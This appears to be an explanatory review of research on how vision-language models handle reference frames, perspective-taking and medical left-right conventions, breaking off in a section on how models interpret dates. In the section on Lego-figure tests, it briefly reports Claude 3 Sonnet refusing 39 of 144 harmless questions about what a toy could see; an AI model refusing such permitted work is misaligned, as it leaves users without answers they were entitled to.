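Unlike a ball, a car has its own front. English speakers often say "in front of the car" when they mean the side its headlights are on, so GPT-4o may have learned both meanings and used them inconsistently. When the question specified no viewpoint, its answers about "behind" matched the object's frame slightly more often than the viewer's (66% against 64%), which is consistent with a conflict of conventions. But the objects also differ in size and shape, which could make depth harder to judge. Checking whether the errors occur mainly at positions where the two frames give different answers would help separate these explanations.

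### Asking for another frame

Lee and colleagues then specified the other frames in questions that began "From the car's viewpoint" or "From the woman's viewpoint". All nine models scored close to 50%. GPT-4o averaged about 53% in the object's frame and 49% in the woman's.

A model that located everything correctly but ignored the instruction and always answered in the viewer's frame would score 50%, the same as guessing. The woman and the object both face sideways, so their left is at right angles to the viewer's left. Over the full circle, an answer in the viewer's frame is therefore also correct in the woman's or object's frame at exactly 18 of the 36 positions. Accuracy on these scenes can't show whether a model made errors in changing frames or never changed them.

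The probability curves are more informative. A model that followed the viewer's curve exactly would have an error of 50 against either of the other frames. InternLM-XComposer2's error against the object's frame was about 54 with no viewpoint in the question and 51 when it was told to use that frame, so the instruction hardly changed its answers. GPT-4o's error fell from about 51 to 45, so the instruction had some effect, but not enough to make it use the object's frame reliably.

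Naming a viewpoint could lower accuracy even when the model already used that viewpoint. InternLM-XComposer2's accuracy in the viewer's frame fell by 7 points when the question included "From the camera's viewpoint", and LLaVA-1.5-13B's fell by 15. Such phrases are rare in captions, so the models may have had little chance to learn what they mean.

A better test would have the person or object face the camera. A model that ignored the instruction would then get left and right wrong almost every time. Such tests exist for people in a scene, and *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5-13B fail when the person's orientation doesn't match the viewer's.

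### English conventions in Tamil and Hausa

Hausa speakers would usually call the far side of a ball its front, and Tamil speakers would swap left and right. Lee and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o changes its convention with the language. They translated the questions with Google Translate and kept 109 languages, after removing 23 in which the model didn't give usable yes-or-no answers or the questions' meaning changed when they were translated back.

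GPT-4o fitted the English pattern best in both languages:

| Pattern in the viewer's frame | English | Tamil | Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection (usual in English) | 35.8 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| Rotation (usual in Tamil) | 57.3 | 55.2 | 56.1 |
| Translation (usual in Hausa) | 53.7 | 51.1 | 53.0 |

The figures are errors, so lower is better. GPT-4o's answers also favoured the viewer's frame in nearly all the other languages, except for a few such as Kurdish and Amharic, where they were close to random.

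Translated prompts may not be a fair test of these languages. Translating a question back into English can confirm that the Hausa word means "in front of", but can't show that a Hausa speaker would have phrased the question that way. A sentence that reads like translated English may also lead a model to use English conventions. Questions written by native speakers would avoid this problem, and Lee and colleagues suggest adding human annotation.

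The choice of pictures may matter more. The language comparison used the scenes with cars, horses and sofas, where a speaker could use the object's own front, but the differences between Hausa, Tamil and English are clearest for things with no front, like the balls. The comparison also used only four positions of the basketball. No speakers of the languages answered the same questions, and Lee and colleagues instead took the human preferences from earlier linguistic research. According to that research, Hausa also allows the English reading of front and back, though speakers like it less and may find it confusing.

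So the results are good evidence that GPT-4o applies English conventions to translated questions, but weaker evidence that it misunderstands Hausa speakers. If it does misunderstand them, translated training data are a likely reason. Lee and colleagues point out that developers of multilingual models rely heavily on machine-translated captions. Translating "the dog is in front of the tree" word for word produces a Hausa caption that follows the English convention. A model that learned correctly from many such captions would apply the English convention to Hausa.

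Lee and colleagues cite a study that found a similar effect in people. Speakers of Indigenous languages who were more proficient in Spanish used the reflected viewer's frame more in their own language.

### Where the answer comes from inside a model

A VLM cuts a picture into small square patches. Its vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a position code for the patch's row and column. A language model then receives the encoded patches in sequence and writes the answer. Information about left and right could come from what the patches show, from the encoder's position codes, or from the order and numbering of the patches in the language model.

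Mirroring a picture changes all of these at once. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, kept every pixel in place and mirrored only the position codes. In a grid of W columns numbered from 0, a patch in column w gets the code for column W − 1 − w, so with 36 columns, a patch in column 3 gets the code for column 32. If the answer depends on these codes, the model should respond as though someone had flipped the picture.

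In five models from the Qwen and InternVL families, mirroring the encoder's codes produced the same answer as flipping the picture on 84–93% of 383 left-right questions. Mirroring the numbering or the order of the patches in the language model changed less than 3% of answers. Removing the column codes in three of the models lowered left-right accuracy to 48–50% (guessing gives 50%) but changed up-down accuracy by at most 5.6 points.

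#### The half-grid shift

When a question has only two possible answers, any disturbance that changes a model's answer will look like a reversal of left and right. Cui and colleagues therefore tried other changes to the codes, using "geometry-consistent" questions, which a model had answered correctly for both the original picture and its mirror image. Shifting the codes sideways by half the grid, with codes that ran off one edge returning at the other, flipped 77.6–84.0% of these answers.

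Cui and colleagues warn that the shift also changes direction, so this result is not clear evidence that mirroring has no special effect. Suppose a cup is in column 5 and a plate in column 30 of a 36-column grid. After a shift of 18 columns, the cup has the code for column 23 and the plate has the code for column 12, so the cup now seems to be to the right of the plate. The shift always reverses the left-right order of two objects in opposite halves of the picture and keeps the order of two objects in the same half.

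The objects' order also explains only part of the effect, because disrupting the codes flips answers too. In InternVL3-2B, the shift flipped 97% of the answers where it kept the two objects in order and 83% where it reversed them. Random shuffles of the columns give a clearer comparison. They flipped 19–31 percentage points more answers when they reversed the two objects than when they kept the order, but even the shuffles that kept the order flipped 17–44%.

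The What'sUp photographs provide another check, because a confused model can also answer "on" or "under". Mirroring the encoder's position codes moved 72–95% of geometry-consistent left-right answers to the opposite side. The evidence is strong that these models get left and right mainly from those codes, but 84% and 93% should not be taken as the exact size of the effect. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and all the questions used the viewer's frame.

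The remaining mistakes seem to come from losing track of which object the question is about, or from favouring "left" or "right", rather than from choosing the wrong frame. Cui and colleagues swapped the two objects in each question, which should have reversed the answer. On 64–93% of the questions a model had got wrong, it gave the same answer again. A model that consistently used another person's left and right would be wrong both times, but would still reverse its answer.

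#### A small model that learns left and right

Models can learn left and right from matched pictures and captions if the captions are suitable. In *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026) trained small models on pictures made of a single row of ten pixels. Each picture contained one or two numbered objects, and those with two had captions such as "17 is on the left of 19".

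The models learned the relation and could apply it to pairs of objects that had never appeared together in training. Training on more kinds of objects helped a lot, but more arrangements of the same objects made little difference. This suggests that real models might benefit more from captions about many different things than from many pictures of the same cup and plate.

The models did this through attention, which determines how much each part of the input contributes to the next step of the calculation. In one of the trained model's attention heads, the weight increased from left to right across the picture, so the object farther right usually got more weight, whichever object it was. This "symmetry breaking" came from an interaction between the position codes and the objects' own vectors. Without that interaction, the model could still recognize which objects were present but not their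 order, and accuracy fell to about 50%.

The number of layers in the text encoder also mattered. One layer was enough when all the captions had the same form. When the training data included both "17 is on the left of 19" and "19 is on the right of 17", a single-layer encoder failed to learn that they describe the same picture, but a two-layer encoder succeeded. Both captions use the viewer's frame, so Yamamoto and colleagues didn't test what happens when captions use different frames.

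#### Positions that CLIP's score misses

CLIP's vision encoder retains information about where things are, even though CLIP does poorly on left and right. CLIP normally makes one vector for the whole picture and one for the whole caption, then scores how well they match. Using this score, CLIP answered 49.6% of 3,918 left-right questions from VG-Relation correctly. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Readout Blindness*, got 90.5% from the same encoder without further training.

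They did this by changing how they read the encoder's output. Their method finds the patches that best match each noun in the caption, then compares the centres of the two groups. If the cup's centre is 0.3 of the way across the picture and the plate's is 0.7, "the cup is left of the plate" scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the reverse caption scores −0.4. When the researchers paired the captions with unrelated pictures, accuracy fell to 49.0%, so the method wasn't simply picking the more plausible sentence.

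Li and colleagues also prove that any score that ignores word order must treat "the cup is left of the plate" and "the plate is left of the cup" as identical, however well the encoder is trained. CLIP doesn't fully fit this case, because its text encoder gave different vectors to the two captions in every pair and its scores never tied. The theorem therefore doesn't fully explain CLIP's failure, which is an experimental result.

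The paper's claim that the encoder retains direction needs qualifying, because the encoder supplies only the positions of the cup and the plate. The researchers supply the rule that "left" means toward the left edge of the picture. The experiment therefore shows that CLIP's features contain the information a model would need to answer, but not that CLIP has learned the word "left".

That fixed rule also makes the method a useful check on frames. It agreed with the label on 92.9% of the Visual Spatial Reasoning captions that are true only in the viewer's frame, but on just 22.4% of the 67 captions that are true only in the object's frame. A conflict of conventions produces this kind of error rate, 77.6% where guessing would give about 50%. The method finds objects well but is usually wrong when the caption writer meant another frame.

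### Newer models

Li and colleagues also tested Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from April 2026. When they asked it questions directly, it scored 99.4% on a set of What'sUp photographs where guessing would score 25%, and 88.0% on the left-right captions from Visual Spatial Reasoning. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B scored 99.4% and 83.8%.

Like the earlier What'sUp scores, these results are excellent for the viewer's frame but provide little evidence about the object's frame. Only 67 of the 1,201 Visual Spatial Reasoning captions in the test depend on the object's frame, so a model that used only the viewer's frame could still score about 94%.

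The test method affects newer models' scores too. On VG-Relation, Qwen3.6-27B chose the right caption 89.7% of the time when asked "Which of the following captions correctly describes the image?" When the researchers instead compared the probabilities the model assigned to each caption, it was right 74.8% of the time. A study that measures confidence from caption probabilities could therefore underestimate how well the model answers questions.

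Chen and colleagues, who developed AlloEgo-VLM, track how often a model fails to mention the frame it is using, which a yes-or-no test doesn't measure. They use GPT-4o to check each answer for wording such as "from the perspective of". They also score the viewer's-frame answer and the other-frame answer separately, each out of ten. FoREST applies a similar idea to language models that are given no picture, so problems with vision can't affect the result.

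### Training data or architecture?

The experiments on CLIP suggest that its training, rather than its encoder's architecture, keeps it from learning the viewer's left and right. A small model of the same type learns them from suitable captions, and the full-sized encoder already contains the positions of the objects. The likely problems are that useful captions are rare and that CLIP can usually match pictures to captions without checking which side anything is on.

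Training can also improve a model's answers without improving its vision encoder. Cui and colleagues took a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B that other researchers had trained on spatial tasks and combined its language model with the original vision encoder. This combination kept the whole improvement in accuracy. Combining the trained version's encoder with the original language model gave accuracy about 4 points below the original model's. This result comes from only one model, and parts trained together may work badly when separated.

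The preference for the viewer's frame is harder to explain because the data and the architecture both favour it. Captions use the viewer's frame more often, but a model would probably learn it sooner even if they used both frames equally, because the object's frame takes extra geometry.

The front-behind results are better evidence than the left-right results that training data can set a model's default convention. For a ball, the English and Hausa conventions give opposite answers, and neither requires more geometry. Nothing obvious in the architecture favours the English one. So when GPT-4o follows English usage in Hausa, it is probably because of its training data or the translated wording of the question.

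None of these studies varied the proportion of captions using each reference frame while keeping the pictures, the number of captions and the model the same. That experiment could start with Yamamoto and colleagues' small models, which would take little compute, although their numbered pixels would first have to be given a front.

### Left and right in medical images

Radiology uses the patient's left and right. On a standard chest X-ray or abdominal scan, the patient's left side appears on the right of the picture, as though the doctor were facing the patient. A caption on an ordinary website would usually call that side of the picture "right". A model trained on both kinds of text has to identify the picture as a scan and switch to the patient's left and right.

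Switching frames takes almost no geometry here, unlike with the horse. Once the model recognizes a standard scan, it can always look for the left kidney on the right of the picture. A model that can find kidneys but regularly chooses the wrong one is probably getting the convention wrong.

*Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026) asked models to draw a box around structures such as "Left Kidney". An answer counted as a side error if the centre of its box was in the opposite half of the picture from the centre of the correct box. This scoring required no assumption about how the scan was displayed, but the models still needed to know the display convention to find the correct kidney.

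Each model had 56 usable answers. GPT-5.5 never chose the wrong side, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.1 and the Chinese model GLM-4V-Plus did so about three quarters of the time. Guessing would be wrong about half the time, and would almost never be wrong on three quarters of 56 questions. The two models therefore seem to have been biased toward the wrong side, as they would be if they applied the viewer's left to a scan. That explanation wasn't tested directly. One way to test it would be to ask the same models for "the kidney on the left side of the picture".

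The wide range of results is also a reason not to treat this as a flaw that all VLMs share, and the paper doesn't. *Your other Left!* (2025) reported that VLMs failed to identify relative positions in medical images. GPT-5.5's perfect score shows that a general-purpose model can now get the sides right, at least on this small set. OpenAI doesn't say what changed, so the improvement could have come from more medical data, better reasoning about the display or something else.

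Specialized medical models can have trouble with sides too. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) measured how often the answers of two medical VLMs followed a change to one detail, such as the size of a finding or the side of the body. When the changed detail came in a new prompt, the two models' answers followed a change of side 3.4% and 26.3% of the time, compared with 42.4% and 71.9% for a change in whether something was present. Forcing the models to begin their own reply with the changed detail raised the figures for side to only 17.2% and 47.4%.

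With the same treatment, one model followed changes in size 72.5% of the time, up from 17.5%, so it could evidently use that information when it appeared in its own words. Recovery was weaker for changes in side, which suggests that the models may represent left and right poorly. However, some comparisons used fewer than 25 questions, and the experiment measured only whether answers followed an edit, so it does not show whether the models would have chosen the wrong kidney.

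A model that has learned the radiological convention still needs information about how each image was displayed. Cui and colleagues note that mirroring a selfie, or showing a radiograph in a different display convention, changes which answer is correct in the viewer's frame. If software has flipped a scan before the model receives it, the rule that the patient's left is on the right of the picture always gives the wrong side. A printed "L" or "R" on the film can prevent the mistake if the model reads it and gives it more weight than the usual layout.

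## Can models answer from another person's viewpoint?

Models are still much worse at answering from another person's viewpoint than from the camera's, even when the question names the person. In tests published in September 2026, GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 correctly answered 80–84% of questions from the camera's viewpoint, but only 43–56% from the viewpoint of a person or object in the picture.

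Questions about another person's viewpoint name the viewpoint to use, so ambiguity can't explain a wrong answer. The model has either kept using its default frame or switched frames and got the geometry wrong.

Psychologists divide perspective-taking into two levels. Level 1 is working out whether someone else can see an object, and Level 2 is working out how the object looks to them, including whether it is on their left or right.

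### What the errors should look like

The errors have three likely explanations. A model might keep to a default frame it learned from its data. It might be weak at mental rotation, which means working out how a scene looks after a turn. Or it might favour a particular word or answer option whatever the picture shows.

These explanations predict different errors. Suppose a picture shows a person from above, with a number on the floor ahead of them and slightly to one side, and the model has to say whether the number is on the person's left or right. If the person faces the top of the picture, their left is also the viewer's left, but if they face the bottom, it is the viewer's right. If they face the right edge, the number appears to the right of them in the picture whether it is on their left or their right, so an answer in the viewer's frame is correct half the time.

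| What the model does | Accuracy when the person faces the same way as the viewer | Sideways | The opposite way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the viewer's left and right | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Swaps left and right when the person faces the opposite way | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Rotates the scene correctly | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Guesses, or always gives the same answer | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The woman in the COMFORT scenes always faces sideways. Pictures where the person faces the opposite way are more informative.

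### A monkey behind a card

*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests 103 openly available VLMs on a task called FlipSet. Each picture shows a card with a few characters on it and a plush monkey on the far side. The model has to choose what the monkey sees. For a card with 81 on it, the options are 18 (the intended answer), 81 (the camera's view), 78 (a lookalike) and 87 (unrelated). Each model answers 336 questions, made from 28 cards with the options in 12 different orders.

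The models averaged 8.96% accuracy, below the 25% expected from guessing, and the best scored 33.9%. They answered from the camera's viewpoint in 75.88% of all answers. The paper's abstract gives this figure as a share of errors, but the answer categories in the results add up to 100% only if it is a share of all answers. As a share of errors, it is about 83%.

If the models were only weak at rotation, they would score near 25%, because a model that can't work out the monkey's view would still pick the right option about as often as any other. Scores this far below chance mean that the models were biased toward the answer that is correct from the camera's viewpoint.

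A small part of the bias toward the camera's answer could come from the order of the options. The researchers intended each kind of answer to appear equally often in each position, but the camera's answer comes first in six of the 12 orders and never comes last. A model that always picked option A would get 25% right and give the camera's answer 50% of the time. The models Falcon and OmniLMM have exactly those scores. But option order can't explain the overall result, because models gave the camera's answer well over 50% of the time on average.

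#### Knowing that views differ

Wang and colleagues also gave 24 of the models two simpler tasks with the same pictures. The models averaged 90.4% at recognizing that the monkey's view differs from the camera's, but 26.1% at rotating the characters, which is barely above chance. On the full task, which requires both, they averaged 10.3%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have both abilities but can't combine them. They multiply a model's two scores to get its expected accuracy on the full task. For example, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 100% on recognizing different views and 50.5% on rotation, so its expected accuracy was 50.5%, but it got 33.9%. Of the 24 models, 22 scored below their expected accuracy.

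Defaulting to the camera's frame would explain the shortfall about as well. A model that guesses at rotation scores 25% on the rotation task, where nothing favours the camera's answer. If it falls back on the camera's view when the full task mentions the monkey, it scores below 25% there, even though it has no rotation skill to combine with anything. Rotation clearly matters too, because models that did better at it also did better on the full task (a correlation of 0.75).

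#### Does size matter?

The published averages for model families mix large and small models, so they don't show the effect of size directly. Models of about the same size can behave very differently. NVLM, with 72 billion parameters, got 31.0% right and answered from the camera's viewpoint instead 24.7% of the time, while 360VL, with 70 billion, got 6.8% right and answered from the camera's viewpoint 76.2% of the time.

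Scores for two large models suggest that size may help within a family. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 33.9%. The three Qwen models averaged 17.3%, so the two smaller ones averaged about 9%. The 38-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 model scored 31.0%, and the other five InternVL models averaged about 8%. This goes against the idea that larger models stick more firmly to the wrong frame, but it covers only two families, and the models within each may also differ in age and training.

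#### The answer key

The scoring assumes that the monkey sees the characters upside down, as someone across a table sees a page lying flat. But Wang and colleagues describe the card as standing upright, with the camera facing its front and the monkey facing its back. From there, the monkey would see a mirror image of the characters if the card is see-through, and a blank back if it isn't.

| Front of the card | Upside down (the answer key) | Through the card from behind |
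|---|---|---|
| 81 | 18 | 18, with the 1 reversed |
| q | b | p |
| d | p | b |
| nod | pou | bon |

Neither the question nor the caption of the example picture mentions a card lying flat, and the caption refers to what the monkey sees "on the back of a card". The difference between a flat card and a see-through one hardly matters for 81, but it does for letters. DeepSeek-VL-7B-Chat reasoned that a "q" would look like a "p" from the opposite side, which is correct for a see-through card but counted as an error because the answer key gives "b".

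The finding that models mostly repeat the camera's view holds despite the faulty answer key. Even if every answer that didn't repeat the camera's view had been right, average accuracy would be only 24%. But the faulty key makes the models' behaviour harder to interpret. A model that infers that the back of the card is blank has no correct option, and it might pick 81 because those are the only characters on the card. A model might also pick 81 because it treats both sides as having the same text.

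This problem casts more doubt on the conclusion about combining abilities. The rotation task only requires the model to perform a geometric transformation, whereas the question about the monkey requires it to decide which transformation applies. A model that could turn text upside down, but noticed that the card was upright, would do well on the first and badly on the second. Photographing the card flat on the floor between the camera and the monkey would remove the problem. Knowing how people answer the existing questions would also help, but Wang and colleagues don't report this.

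### Turning the person a little at a time

The Rotating Figure Task puts the symbol on the floor, where it looks upside down to someone facing the other way. Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted the task from research on people and tested four OpenAI models on it in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*. Each picture shows a room from above, with a person who may face any direction and an arrow marking their line of sight. The researchers instructed the models to consider the person's perspective as well as their own, and to watch for a 6 that looks like a 9 from another angle.

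The models did fairly well on level 1. When asked whether the person could see the symbol, o4-mini was right 98–99% of the time if the person faced roughly the same way as the viewer or the opposite way, and 81–83% of the time at angles in between.

Level 2 was much harder. The table gives estimated accuracy by how far the person's direction differs from the viewer's:

| Question | Model | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
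|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it on the person's left or right? | GPT-4o | 78% | 59% | 44% | 19% |
| Is it on the person's left or right? | o3 | 61% | 56% | 50% | 66% |
| Which symbol does the person see? | GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 51% | 21% | 7% |
| Which symbol does the person see? | GPT-4o | 31% | 28% | 34% | 54% |
| Which symbol does the person see? | o4-mini | 45% | 28% | 32% | 57% |
| Which symbol is on the person's left (or right)? | GPT-4o | 75% | 42% | 17% | 2% |
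| Which symbol is on the person's left (or right)? | o3 | 77% | 52% | 27% | 31% |

GPT-4o's accuracy on left-right questions falls from 78% to 19% as the person turns around, which is the pattern expected from a model that uses the viewer's frame. GPT-4o-mini shows the same pattern on questions about the symbol's appearance.

The reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved differently. Prunty and colleagues plotted the models' accuracy around the full circle and found M-shaped curves, with peaks where the person faced the same way as the viewer or the opposite way, and dips in between. Correct rotation would give a flat line. In earlier studies, people took longer to answer as the figure turned further away, but stayed accurate.

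The peaks suggest that the models used a shortcut, such as swapping left and right, or turning a 6 into a 9, when the person faces the opposite way. This works at 180 degrees but not at 90. A model using this shortcut accounts for the person's viewpoint, so a fixed preference for the viewer's frame can't explain its errors.

GPT-4o seems to have overused the shortcut for symbols. It was right only 31% of the time when the person faced nearly the same way as the viewer, perhaps because the instructions had mentioned 6 and 9. It therefore seemed to keep the viewer's frame for left and right but not for how symbols looked.

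The curve is indirect evidence of the shortcut, which the researchers inferred from accuracy alone. The models also had trouble telling which way the person was facing, especially when the person faced a corner of the room, which could explain some of the dips. Invalid answers also lowered o3's scores.

### Instructions from across a shelf

Prunty and colleagues gave the same four models the Director Task, in which a person called the director stands behind a four-by-four grid of shelves and asks for an object. Some compartments have opaque backs, so the director can't see what is in them. If the director asks for the smallest star, the model should ignore any stars in those compartments. If the director asks for the leftmost book from their own point of view, the model should choose the one furthest to the viewer's right.

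The table compares accuracy when the director's view matters with accuracy when it makes no difference:

| Model | Nothing relevant hidden | A hidden object also fits | "Topmost" or "bottommost" | "Leftmost" or "rightmost" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 8% | 39% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 13% | 35% | 19% |
| o4-mini | 66% | 17% | 76% | 11% |
| o3 | 97% | 37% | 85% | 77% |

The result for o4-mini is good evidence of a default frame. In the Rotating Figure Task, it was right about left and right more than 60% of the time when the person faced the opposite way. In this task, the director always faces the opposite way, and o4-mini scored only 11%. It could reverse left and right, but mostly didn't when it also had to find an object.

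Misreading the images isn't the main cause. When the researchers presented the grids as text, the models did better overall, but the same differences between conditions appeared.

The o3 model handled the director's left and right well, which at this angle only requires swapping the two, but it often chose objects the director couldn't see. Working out what someone else can see is supposed to be the easier level of perspective-taking, and o3 had been fairly steady when asked about it directly. So a good score on direct questions doesn't guarantee that a model will use the same information while carrying out a request.

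### "East" in 27 of 36 trials

Some errors have little to do with anyone's viewpoint. In *Beyond Recognition*, Góral, Ziarko and colleagues (2025) photographed Lego figures next to objects in 144 arrangements and asked nine models seven questions about each. The models could answer in their own words, so the order of options did not affect their answers.

GPT-4o, the best model at perspective-taking, correctly gave the object's compass direction from the figure 98.6% of the time, with the top of the picture defined as north. It was 87.5% accurate on whether the figure could see the object, 72.9% on which way the figure was facing, and 59.0% on where the object was from the figure's viewpoint.

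GPT-4-Turbo usually answered "east" when asked which way the figure faced. It gave that answer for 31 of 36 pictures without other objects, and zooming in made little difference. When the researchers added the letters N, E, S and W to the pictures, it still answered "east" in 27 of 36 trials. It also answered "east" for all eight photographs of a real person facing various ways.

Claude 3 Sonnet nearly always answered west, and Llama 3.2 often answered south. A preference for the viewer's frame can't produce this pattern, since the question had already fixed the directions. A shared convention wouldn't explain why the default word differed between models. Weak skill may be why a model fell back on a default, but uncertainty alone would probably produce more varied answers.

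Góral and colleagues also tested whether models misjudged what the figure could see because they misread the direction it faced. They added the correct direction to the question, so the model only had to check whether the object lay that way. Accuracy barely improved, which suggests that models also have trouble combining the figure's direction with the object's location. The experiment tested only visibility, not left and right.

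Some failures in the study were unrelated to spatial reasoning. For 39 of the 144 pictures, Claude 3 Sonnet rejected the question about what the figure could see, on grounds such as a Lego toy's lack of eyesight. The later Claude 3.5 Sonnet rarely did this. The tests of the "east" preference used only GPT-4-Turbo, a model from April 2024, so they show that such a bias can be strong but not that current models have it.

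### Newer models

*LeRF* (Xiao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest perspective-taking scores, using a benchmark called OmniSpatial. OmniSpatial's questions use the viewpoint of the camera, a person or object in the picture, or an imagined observer.

| Model | Camera | Person or object | Imagined observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81.4% | 55.9% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.3% | 49.7% | 45.8% |
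| Claude Sonnet 5 (high effort) | 84.3% | 48.1% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.2% | 47.1% | 44.6% |

Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, does nearly as well as the commercial ones. All four models lose at least 25 percentage points when the viewpoint moves away from the camera. Extra reasoning doesn't reliably help. Claude Sonnet 5 scored higher at high effort than at medium effort when answering from the viewpoint of a person or object (48.1% against 42.6%), but lower when answering from the viewpoint of an imagined observer (45.8% against 49.4%).

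More capable models have come out since. *Humanity's First Exam*, a November 2026 Google benchmark by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, covers many of them but doesn't settle whether they are better at taking other viewpoints. It has 544 questions that people find easy, in 20 categories, none of which is about another person's viewpoint. The closest category, spatial reasoning, has 68 questions on matters such as what is in front of or behind something else. A few of these might require taking another viewpoint, but most of the benchmark's questions are private.

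The benchmark shows rapid progress on easy questions in general. Claude Sonnet 5 got 66.6% right on a single try, and its successor Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 91.7%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 97.8%. Kelly and colleagues also tested models on groups of four related spatial and positional questions, with four tries at each question. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on all 16 tries for 90% of the groups, and Claude Fable 5.2 for 74%. Misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture still caused 31% of wrong answers across the 18 main models, more than any other type of error. The newest models have probably improved at perspective-taking too, but we can't know by how much without running tests like OmniSpatial on them.

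### Default or missing skill?

The clearest example of a default frame comes from LLaVA-1.5-13B, an older model. In *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models*, it scored 100% when a figure's viewpoint roughly matched the viewer's and 0% when the two were roughly opposite. A model that couldn't tell left from right would have scored about 50% in both cases.

LLaVA also had some information about which way the figure was facing, since activity in some of its internal units varied smoothly with that direction even before any extra training. The researchers then fine-tuned it with special tokens for the body's joint positions and facing direction, and accuracy on opposite viewpoints rose to 95% in one version. The original model had evidently encoded the direction without using it. But the fine-tuning also taught it to use the direction, so the result doesn't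 show that it had the whole skill beforehand.

The same version's accuracy rose from 14% to 86% on everyday photographs with opposite viewpoints, but fell from 83% to 58% on those with matching viewpoints. Both frames give the same answer when the viewpoints match, so picking the wrong frame can't explain the fall. The model may have learned to swap left and right too readily.

Newer models show a weaker preference for the camera's viewpoint. Fan, Yin and Li (2026), in *OrientSAM*, separated the items in the ViewSpatial benchmark where the camera's answer and the reference object's conflict from those where they agree. On the conflict items, eight models gave the camera's answer 60% of the time on average and the correct one 40%. Guessing between the two would give 50% each. A model that used the camera's frame on a fifth of these items and guessed on the rest would produce the same result.

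Results on the items without a conflict suggest that the models lack skill. The eight models averaged only 64% on these items, even though a model that ignored the named viewpoint could have answered them all correctly.

Fan and colleagues also tested two sizes each of Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. On conflict items, the larger models gave the camera's answer slightly more often, at 64% against 61% for Qwen2.5-VL and 59% against 56% for Qwen3-VL. The larger models may have been worse at these questions in general rather than more biased toward the wrong frame, because they were also less accurate where the frames agree, by about 16 and 5 percentage points. The study didn't measure the probability of each answer, which would be needed to tell whether the larger models' errors were more confident.

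The most direct evidence that the skill is missing comes from Xiao and colleagues, who asked Qwen3.5-9B to mark a person's position in a picture and draw arrows for the person's front, left and up. It put the position close to the right place in 92% of pictures, but got all three arrows within 15 degrees of the correct direction in only 1%. Few models have had practice at drawing such arrows, which may explain some of the failure. After training on examples, Qwen3.5-9B got all three right in 43% of pictures.

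Training on the arrows alone lowered the model's overall OmniSpatial score from 52.8% to 40.9%, perhaps because the narrow training damaged its general reasoning. When Xiao and colleagues then rewarded it for correct answers to spatial questions, the score rose to 58.0%. The same rewards without the arrow training produced a score of about 54%. Knowing which way a person faces seems to help, but the model also has to learn to use that knowledge when it answers.

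Accuracy rose from 47.1% to 54.0% on questions about the viewpoint of a person or object and from 44.6% to 55.7% on questions about an imagined observer's viewpoint, but fell from 80.2% to 74.3% on questions about the camera's. The trained model drew arrows on only 3% of the camera questions, so it rarely treated them as questions about someone else's viewpoint.

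## How do models settle "today", "next Wednesday" and 03/04?

Many current models answer undated questions about the present with outdated facts, even when they have learned the newer ones. Including the date in the question usually corrects the answer, but including it in the system prompt (the instructions that come before a user's message) often doesn't. There is much less evidence about how models interpret dates like 03/04 or meetings that move "forward".

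### Many present moments in one corpus

Writers normally use "now" to mean the time of writing. A training corpus mixes sentences from many years, often without their dates, so "now" refers to many different times within it.

Suppose a company had one chief executive from 2015 to 2023 and has had another since the start of 2024. A corpus has equal numbers of sentences from each year from 2015 to 2025 that name "the current chief executive", so 9/11 of them name the first person. If the input has no date, the mixture model gives that person a probability of 9/11, or 82%, and the newer one 18%. These probabilities match how often past writers meant each person, but someone who asks in 2026 almost certainly means the newer one.

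Real corpora can lean toward the past even when they include recent text. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and measured which month's versions each model predicted best, calling that month the model's effective cutoff. RedPajamas, an open model, had an effective cutoff in mid-2019, even though its training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the data were versions from before 2023, because web crawls had picked up old copies and the deduplication software had missed them.

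Pythia's training data contained three copies of the same March 2020 version of Wikipedia, and its effective cutoff was March 2020. A version of Pythia trained without the duplicates had an earlier cutoff. This is fairly good evidence that the version that appears most often in the training data determines the default. In the Pythia and LLaMA families, models of all sizes had the same effective cutoff within each family.

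Models' answers to questions lagged too. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) compiled 20,148 questions that each had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2's training data ran to September 2022, but its answers best matched the facts of 2019.

| Score out of 100 | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the 2022 answer | 10.4 | 13.0 | 17.2 |
| Against whichever year's answer fits best | 41.1 | 45.5 | 55.9 |
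| Against the 2022 answer, after fine-tuning on 2022 answers | 17.6 | 20.5 | 27.9 |

The scores measure word overlap with the correct answer. Before fine-tuning, the 2022 score was 25%, 29% and 31% of the best-fitting year's score, from the smallest model to the largest, so the larger models' answers were slightly less outdated. The study didn't measure the models' confidence.

Fine-tuning helped even though neither the training nor the test questions mentioned a date. The two sets came from different Wikipedia pages, so the model had probably already learned many of the newer facts, and fine-tuning only changed which year's facts it gave by default. Including the year and five example answers from 2022 in the prompt raised the largest model's score almost as much, to 27.4.

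### The year a model assumes

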